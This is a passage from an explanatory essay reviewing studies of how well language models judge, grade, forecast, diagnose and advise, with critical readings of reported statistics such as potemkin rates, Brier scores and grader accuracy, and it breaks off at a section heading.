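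Both the people and the model agents ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favored transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also value, while the people gave more weight to two aspects of style, manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they reason about content, and models because of patterns in their training text. However, the experiment recorded only their choices, not how they made them.

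### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can also explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but produced words that did not rhyme when asked to write in it. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognize the failure. The paper names this phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

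Their theory explains why an exam can test people but may fail to test models. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant text, such as a poem, as a valid or an invalid use of the concept. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set of questions a keystone set S:

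if a person's f agrees with f* on everything in S, then f = f*

A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and it can then pass an exam on that concept despite the misunderstanding.

To measure this, the researchers tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define and then apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

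The published "potemkin rate" is the error rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it for classification, where random guessing would be right half the time, so that a rate of 1 matches chance. They did not double it for the other tasks.

| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
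| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5–33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

A reader who took 0.55 for an ordinary error rate would think that the models misclassified most examples, when they got nearly three-quarters right.

The main objection is that people do this too, as when students memorize definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they do not report how often people fail the same tasks. Without that figure, the results show a gap between defining a concept and applying it, but not that the gap is unique to models.

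Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioral scientists to label them. Whether a post shows a particular bias is a matter of judgment, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Asking for a single definition might be too easy a test of whether a model understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer tests, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do this only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

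Another test avoids the problem of labels. Nine models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was an example. Once the doubling is removed from the scores, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32% and o3-mini, a model trained to reason, in under 2%, so at least some models can mostly avoid this kind of inconsistency. But when models had to write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers, o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones 33% of the time, compared with 31% for all nine models.

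These experiments examine how models apply a general rule to a particular case. A chatbot might correctly explain to the engineer what "excessive demand" means but still misjudge whether her treatment meets that definition, even when it has the right figures.

### An exam for judges

A judge has to find the right rule as well as apply it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and a two-hour written judgment on an invented case. The models could search a database of legal commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

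The official jury marked the written judgments, and Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark them:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 74% | 40% | 70% |
| Written judgment, marked by the jury (out of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Jury's marks for use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o (out of 100) | 88 | 90 | 85 |

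Claude's 40% is misleading because a rate limit let it answer only 30 questions, and it got 20 of those right. The other two models averaged 72% on the knowledge test. A candidate needed 50 points to pass the written part, but fundamental errors would have disqualified all three models regardless of their scores.

Karp and colleagues see a gap between retrieving facts and reasoning about them. But a score of 72% does not mean that a model knew the law. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest from three options, its expected score would be:

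k + (1 − k)/3

A score of 72% then corresponds to knowing 58% of the answers. If a judgment depended on four provisions and the model had an independent 58% chance of knowing each, it would know all four only about 11% of the time. The jury had expected a good candidate to score above 90%.

Many mistakes in the written judgments were factual. The models cited articles that did not exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. The zeros for legal provisions may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as poor reasoning. The models did far better when the facts were in the text they were given. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates and fees with about 98% accuracy.

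The exam also gives more weight to the reasons than to the decision. The jury considered Claude's decision largely correct, although the justification contradicted itself and cited the wrong law. GPT-4.1 scored higher but addressed a legal problem the case did not contain. Someone who only wanted to know who should win might have preferred Claude's answer. Still, one correct decision is weak evidence of good judgment when there are little more than two possible outcomes, especially if the reasons are wrong.

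GPT-4o's marks show how easily such a text can be mistaken for a good one. GPT-4o had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis, yet it gave every model 28 out of 30 for the legal provisions. Its highest and lowest totals differed by only five points, while the jury's differed by 29. The jury members said they had also found the judgments convincing at first.

### Whether a grader needs to know the answer

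Grading allows a more direct comparison of knowledge and judgment, because a model can answer a question itself before it grades another model's answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way on 21 tasks. The models judged whether answers from three generally weaker models were correct.

Grading appears to depend heavily on knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B graded answers with an F1 score of 0.89 when it had answered the question correctly itself and 0.33 when it had not. All 11 models graded better on questions they had answered correctly.

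A grader with no judgment at all could produce the same gap. Suppose it marks every answer as correct. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is the share p of answers that really are correct, so:

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

A grader that marks every answer correct would have an F1 score of 0.89 on questions it can answer and 0.33 on those it can't, if the weaker models get 80% of the first group right and 20% of the second. The real graders also marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro.

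Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. Across 33 combinations of model and dataset, all the correlations were positive, but 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to produce them.

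This conclusion is too strong, because two yes-or-no results can have a low correlation even when error rates differ greatly. Take a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and grades 85% of answers correctly. If the Pearson correlation between the two were 0.25, it would grade 91% of answers correctly on questions it could answer and 71% on questions it couldn't, making its error rate about three times as high on the second group. Even if all its grading mistakes were on questions it couldn't answer, the correlation would be only 0.64.

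A grader can sometimes judge an answer without knowing the right one, for example by noticing a calculation error or seeing that the answer names a city when the question asks for a year. Correct judgments of this kind are the best candidate in these experiments for good judgment without knowledge of the deciding fact. But a grader could also judge many of these answers correctly just by knowing that most answers to hard questions are wrong.

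Graders also failed to use knowledge that they had. On MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly itself, even Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of only about 60% when the answer it was grading was wrong. Lin and colleagues then showed each grader its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between answering and grading by 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this also improved grading by models that could answer more than half of the questions. A wrong reference can make a grader reject a correct answer, so the method is risky for models that know less.

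### How fluent reasoning affects graders

A grader that doesn't know the answer may look for other signs of quality. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied one such sign, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Ten models, including Qwen3-8B itself, then judged the answers with or without the reasoning behind them.

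The paper's "overconfidence" figure is the number of wrong answers that a grader accepted as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead makes the effect clearer:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
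| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept nearly every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter, rejecting most of the wrong answers but also almost half of the right ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, while a grader that rejected every answer would have reached 77%. Tu and colleagues say the stronger models can use reasoning as evidence, which is fair for wrong answers, but the reasoning also made these models reject too many right ones.

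The quality of the writing also mattered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the graders, including the strong ones, were more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also changed the wording of the reasoning while keeping the answer the same, which the study of news outlets did not do. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When these statements came at the beginning, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's share fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. False statements, such as that the orbit takes 100 days, usually lowered acceptance further.

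This is better evidence that presentation influences models' verdicts than a list of keywords is. It doesn't show that models judge by presentation alone, and a person might also distrust an argument that opened with the Earth's orbit. The graders had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them rely more on what they read.

### Supplying the facts

If poor judgment comes from missing facts, supplying the facts should improve it. Karp and colleagues tested the first step, whether a search system improves a model's answers to questions about the law. They compared the model's answers from memory with its answers using two search systems, a simple one that retrieved legal provisions and a full one that also used past rulings and commentary. The ranges below cover two versions of the simple search, one of which included the answer options in the query.

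| Exam | Model | From memory | Simple search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years (249 questions) | GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5% | 67.5–68.7% | 85.1% |
| | Bielik 2.6 | 65.9% | 67.1–68.3% | 77.4% |
| 2025 (50 questions) | GPT-4.1 | 72% | 78–84% | 74% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64% | 54–62% | 67% of 30 questions |
| | Bielik 2.6 | 64% | 72–78% | 70% |

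The full search raised scores by 10 to 16 percentage points on the earlier exams, but Karp and colleagues had used those exams to design it. On the new exam, GPT-4.1 answered one more question correctly with the full search, and Bielik answered three more. Claude did worse with the simple search than from memory, although the same passages helped GPT-4.1. The jury thought that a person with access to all the legal provisions would have scored perfectly, so a good part of the difficulty is finding and using the right passage.

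The table doesn't show whether retrieval improves judgment, because Karp and colleagues used the full search for every written judgment and had none written from memory for comparison. Even with retrieval, no model earned any points for its use of legal provisions.

A supplied fact may not help if it conflicts with what the model has already learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 graders. Each grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to judge the candidate against the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one. For example, when the reference for a question about a goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the grader was supposed to accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

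The table gives the accuracy of four graders on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

| Grader | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B without thinking | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the false reference and half did not. A grader that ignored the reference and relied on memory would accept "Buffon", reject "Lehmann" and score close to 0%. A grader that accepted only answers agreeing with both the reference and its memory would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o's result is closer to that of the second grader, which fits the finding that graders did especially badly on candidates that matched the false reference.

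Lee and colleagues also tested wrong references that matched errors in the graders' stored knowledge. Accuracy hardly fell, so the graders could follow the instructions, and most of the problem came from references that conflicted with that knowledge. The problem was worse when the false reference was a famous person. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor prompts to reason step by step solved the problem.

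This is good evidence that stored knowledge influences a model's judgments, because the researchers changed whether the reference agreed with that knowledge and the verdicts changed. The influence can be useful, since a grader that discounts a false reference is at least right about the facts. It becomes harmful when the supplied fact is new and the stored one is out of date. A chatbot might find the page that gives the visa limit as C$27,162 and still lean towards the C$8,019 it learned in training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions, so newer models may be much less prone to this. But checking an answer against a reference is far simpler than advising someone about a job. A closer test would give the new limit to a model that learned the old one in training, and check whether it advises the engineer to go.

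## How models do on practical problems with a known outcome or expert standard

A chatbot that advises the engineer has to do more than grade an answer or classify a text. It has to find out about her case, weigh what it finds and commit itself to a view. Several tests set models practical problems of this kind, and they differ in how firmly they can say that an answer was right:

| What decides the score | Example | How poor judgment could still score well |
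|---|---|---|
| Later events | forecasting | luck, or copying someone else's forecast |
| A confirmed answer | medical diagnosis | the model read about the case in training |
| Experts' criteria | health advice, moral reasoning | the reply covers the expected points but recommends the wrong thing |
| Readers' approval | replies to people with moral dilemmas | the reply only sounds sensible |

### Questions that later events settle

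A model forecasting a future event can't have memorized the outcome, and its score doesn't depend on a reader's taste. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical question. In mid-October 2025, Nigeria's union of academic staff was on a two-week warning strike and threatening an indefinite one. The question was whether it would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days by the end of the year. One forecasting agent, a program in which a language model searches for information before it answers, put the chance at 72%, and another put it at 30%. The union instead suspended the warning strike and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the first forecast received a Brier penalty of 0.72², or 0.52, and the second 0.30², or 0.09.

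One question proves little, since an event with a 72% chance should fail to happen 28% of the time. Researchers therefore average the penalties over hundreds of questions. Some of them convert the average to a Brier Index, which Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, defines as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers "50%" gets 50.

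ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave them a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test for a difference in accuracy between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

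The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with people's performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

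In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and programs answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The best individuals still seem to be human, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so being a language model doesn't guarantee skill.

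In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). (He has since worked with an AI forecasting company.) So on short questions with a clear yes-or-no answer, the best AI systems now judge about as well as the best people.

The engineer, by contrast, wants to know how her health and career would go if she moved to Toronto, and how they would go if she stayed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the things that researchers have yet to test properly. They are hard to score because nobody will ever see what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

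### How much of the skill comes from finding facts

Forecasting agents read a great deal before they answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, measured how much this helps on 76 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet shows the odds they see:

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or market price | 0.116 |
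| Model with market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone, no model | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and market price | 0.075 |

Search lowered the model's score by 27%, where lower is better. Giving the model the market price instead of search achieved 42% of that improvement, presumably because bettors had already looked up much of what the model would have found. On a larger set of questions, search helped less, lowering the score from 0.123 to 0.114, and the weakest search method hardly helped.

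The first row is weak evidence for judgment without facts. Its score of 0.116 is far better than the 0.25 from always answering "50%", but 0.25 is easy to beat if most of the events in question never happen. A model without search also still has whatever it learned in training about the politicians, companies and courts involved, and lacks only the news.

Other models did much worse without market prices. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Dominus analyzed ForecastBench's own baseline runs, in which models answered the same market questions with and without the market price. Without it, their median Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 a forecaster would score by always answering "50%". With it, the median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price unchanged.

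Most entries on ForecastBench share this weakness. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had already singled out these two, and both look better than the price if they are the only entries tested. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. A high score on market questions can therefore come largely from other people's judgment, much as a model's rating of a news outlet may repeat the outlet's reputation.

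Murphy made a similar comparison with a baseline that uses no language model. For each question, the baseline repeats the market price if there is one and otherwise gives the share of similar past questions that came out "yes". It had a Brier Index of 69.9. Of the four AI systems compared, only Murphy's own, with 73.3, was clearly better. Its advantage came mainly from questions about data series such as share prices. On questions with a market price, it was not clearly better than that price. The baseline resembles Dawes's crude formulas, which also did well by combining a little relevant information in a fixed way.

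Liptay and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to separate finding facts from judging them. They saved about 15 million web documents from the time when their 1,417 questions were written, so that agents could search them without seeing the future. In one condition each agent did its own research. In another, all the models got the same research summaries and could not search:

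| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude was the best forecaster when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both had the same evidence, so its lead seems to come from finding better information. However, an agent that searches also gets more steps to think and follow up doubts, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the information.

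Comparing the agents' scores with that of a base-rate forecast shows how much their judgment adds. The calibration and discrimination figures that Liptay and colleagues report imply that forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.20. Grok was the best calibrated of the four agents but the least accurate, because its discrimination was the weakest.

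### When an agent finds the facts and misjudges them

The agent that gave the Nigerian strike a 72% chance ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had researched the question. It relied mainly on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total" with "no going back". But at the same press conference, the president had also said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook a bargaining position for a commitment. The forecaster that gave 30% took into account that the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands, and that the union usually gave the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike.

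To see how common such mistakes are, expert human forecasters examined 130 questions on which the Claude agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a better forecaster the company had built. They found significant reasoning errors in only 24. Most of the others were sound forecasts where the less likely outcome happened. Some of the reasoning errors were about probability. For example, the agent would show that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then give too little weight to a milder one. In others, it misjudged people, especially what political and business leaders had an incentive to do and whether they would carry out their stated plans.

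The company's better forecaster scored 0.119, against 0.130 for the Claude agent on the same questions. It combined several runs, corrected for past miscalibration and looked for biases in its own reasoning. Another model ranked the themes that each explanation emphasized. Reasons the forecast might be wrong were among the top three in 38% of the better forecaster's explanations and 10% of the Claude agent's. Liptay and colleagues think awareness of uncertainty is the main difference between the two. That is plausible, but they designed the structure of the better forecaster's explanations, so the emphasis may partly reflect a template. A test that added or removed only the step of considering why a forecast might be wrong would show whether that step improves accuracy.

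### Diagnosis by asking and testing

Medicine has many cases in which doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. Many tests of medical AI remove much of the difficulty by giving the model a summary of all the relevant findings and asking it to pick a diagnosis. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King of Microsoft AI in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which has to gather the findings itself. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as the results come in.

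The system identified the correct diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians who could use textbooks and the internet got 36% right, and those without these resources got 22%, according to Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical cases from emergency admissions, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%. The physicians' results suggest that reference works help, but that access to the facts is often not enough for a correct diagnosis, since physicians still have to work out what to look up.

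According to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), the system has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round to distinguish between them. A third argues against whichever diagnosis the group favors. A fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

In one simulated case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass and low-fruit diet, and identified scurvy as a possible cause, which a vitamin C test confirmed. GPT-5 almost certainly had the textbook knowledge that scurvy makes gums bleed. It failed because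 it didn't identify which facts about this patient mattered, so it never ordered the vitamin C test that would have settled the diagnosis.

The extra structure seems to matter less for accuracy than this case suggests. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy by itself, with tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for about the same cost as o3. The underlying model accounted for most of the accuracy, and the structure mainly helped it choose tests more economically. Weaker models may have gained more, since the average improvement across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

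The comparison with physicians is lopsided because, as Park notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch, the doctors were generalists, while a hospital would pass such cases to specialists or a team. The *New England Journal* also publishes its cases, so a model may have read some of them in training. This is less of a concern with the emergency cases, where the system's lead was smaller but still large. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was entirely a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is preparing a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

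In a separate study, researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of emergency patients instead of making it ask for them. The model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The two studies used different cases and scoring, so their percentages don't show whether gathering facts is harder for models than interpreting them.

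These are among the best results for machine judgment on practical problems, and they are for grounded judgment. MAI-DxO has extensive stored medical knowledge, and it gathers facts about the case until it can tell the remaining possibilities apart. A chatbot that treated the engineer's question this way would ask what her treatment costs, check the immigration department's page and ask to see her insurance policy before recommending anything. The study gives no reason to expect the system to do well if the answers to its questions were false.

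### Advice marked against experts' criteria

Most requests for advice have no confirmed answer, but researchers can ask experts what a good reply should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. A reply gains up to ten points for each criterion it meets, or loses up to ten if the criterion describes a fault. Its score is its total as a share of the maximum possible. When the benchmark was released, o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%.

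Suppose a reply earns 10 points for telling a patient to seek urgent care, 6 for asking about other medicines and 4 for plain language, and loses 8 for giving a wrong dose. A reply that met all three criteria but gave a wrong dose would score 12 out of 20, or 60%. A reply that gave no dose and failed only to ask about other medicines would score 14, or 70%. The scores are close, although the wrong dose could poison the patient. Such a total measures general quality fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the decisive fact, in this case the dose, was right.

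HealthBench does reward a model for noticing that it needs more information, which a multiple-choice test can't do. A language model marks the replies, and OpenAI found that its marks agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is reassuring, given that GPT-4o marked the Polish law exam far more generously than the jury did. The physicians' criteria for HealthBench are also more specific than the criteria for that exam.

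Moral problems are harder to mark because thoughtful people can reach different conclusions, so MoReBench, also from 2025, marks the reasoning more than the verdict. Experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for its 1,000 moral scenarios, covering whether a model identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other and makes a workable recommendation. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they did on MoReBench. This separates moral reasoning from other kinds of reasoning, but it does not show that models can reason well about moral problems without reliable factual knowledge, because each scenario supplies its own facts and the model can take them as true.

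### Advice that readers prefer

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare GPT-4o's moral advice with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The result is good evidence that a model's advice can sound as wise as a respected philosopher's. "Correct" here means that readers thought so, and nobody followed up with the people who had written to the column. Readers' approval is perhaps better evidence in ethics than it would be on a question about a visa limit, since many of us can recognize a consideration we had overlooked once someone mentions it. But a letter to a newspaper is an easy case for a model with poor factual knowledge, because the writer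 has already picked out the facts that seem relevant, and neither the columnist nor the model can ask about the rest.

### Advice for a person the model does not know

In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) studied what happens when the facts a model lacks are about the user. They named the problem after a television series in which people's working selves know nothing about their lives outside the office. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job may not mention that their partner has just lost one, or that they have hardly slept for days. The chatbot can then give advice that would suit most people but is wrong for this person.

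Litvak and Liu wrote 30 requests for advice and invented ten people to make them. For each request, they listed facts that could make ordinary advice unsafe. Someone who wants to train for a marathon might have a heart condition, for example. They call these "decision-flip" claims, which are much the same as decision-relevant facts. Five models answered under four conditions. In one they knew nothing about the user. In another they had a "memory", a short summary of the user's age, situation, roles and health. In a third they had no personal facts, only a list of the kinds of things they might not know, such as the user's health, deadlines, finances, past attempts, other roles and feelings. The fourth combined the list with the summary. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

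| What the model had | Harmful advice | Replies with invented details | Relevant unknowns mentioned | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 14.3% | 0.3% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Summary of the user | 9.1% | 6.5% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| List of possible unknowns | 5.0% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| List and summary | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Models given only a list of what they might be missing gave less harmful advice than models given a summary of some of the facts. This may be partly because asking a question commits a model to less. But the replies of the models with only the list were just slightly less useful than those of a model with neither the list nor the summary, and when Claude Sonnet 4 got answers to its questions, its next reply was more useful than its first.

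A memory summary reduced harmful advice in all five models and made the replies more useful. Litvak and Liu emphasize the danger of memory, which also made models invent more and mention fewer unknowns, but the results in the table are more favorable than that emphasis suggests. Some of the decline in unknowns mentioned is desirable, because a model that has learned the user's age need not ask for it. The invented details are a real problem. A model given a few facts about a person seems readier to fill in the rest, as it may do with a familiar name.

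One example is Lin, an invented 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer, who asks for help with a letter telling his doctor that he has decided to stop getting recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 had the summary in both cases. Without the list, it mentioned the cancer but wrote the letter anyway. With the list, it first asked whether he had talked to his oncologist, treating the cancer as something that could change the advice. Lin had arguably made up his mind and only wanted a letter, so how much a model should hold back is itself a matter of judgment.

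The experiment probably overstates how much the list helps. The list's categories, such as health, money and dependents, were also used in the marking, so the models had a hint about the test. The improvement also varied between models. Harmful advice fell from 19.0% to 3.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 14.3% to 10.3% for Qwen3-235B, although Litvak and Liu write that it fell by more than half in every model. A test with real users, who leave things out in their own ways, would be better.

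Even so, the result supports the earlier calculation about decisive facts. For the engineer, a chatbot that has no information about the visa limit but asks what her care costs may be safer than one that has information about her diagnosis and assumes the rest.

### Measuring wisdom as awareness of limits

A team led by psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada wants to center a test of wisdom on this ability. According to the university's *How to make wise AI systems*, the team thinks current models do well on clearly defined tasks but struggle with messy ones because they lack the strategies people use to handle uncertainty. The team proposes training and testing models in metacognition, which includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, adapting to the context, considering other points of view and allowing for different ways a situation might develop. Igor Grossmann,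 one of the team's leaders, says wisdom has seemed "too philosophical, too human-centred to formalize for machines", but that breaking it down into such strategies makes it manageable.

The proposal fits the forecasting and Severance results, in which the better systems gave more attention to what they might have missed. It would also let researchers measure part of wisdom without first settling what wisdom is or whether a machine could have it.

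Many people will object that wisdom is an ideal that no test score can capture. We use ideals to criticize our standards as well as our conduct. If a model scored 95 on a wisdom test and then told a grieving widow to sell her house within the week, we would conclude that the test was flawed. A model could also use a strategy associated with wisdom without being wise. For example, it could consider six points of view and choose the worst. Once developers train for the score, models may use phrases such as "it depends on your circumstances" more often without judging any better, just as tests that reward guessing have encouraged guessing.

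The objection is a good reason not to call a high score wisdom, but a much weaker reason not to use the test to find failures. If a chatbot never asks about the cost of the engineer's treatment, we can call that bad judgment without agreeing on what ideal judgment is. Researchers could also check whether the score measures more than how a model talks by using firmer standards, such as whether models that score higher on metacognition later make better forecasts or more often order the medical test that settles a diagnosis.

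## What happens when people rely on the advice

The engineer with Crohn's disease has to decide how far to believe a few paragraphs of text without seeing the chatbot's hallucination rate or Brier score. Researchers have tested how well readers make such decisions, and court records show some of what happens when readers get them wrong.

### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and readers could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could read the model's explanation but couldn't see the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

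Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one in only 59–60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, readers' confidence in the answers differed from the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Some of this error comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered all levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and a reader who expected its usual performance would have overrated it. The choice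 of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some replies had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but did not help them identify the right ones. Readers ranked 54% of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference.

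### Why fluency is a weaker sign in models

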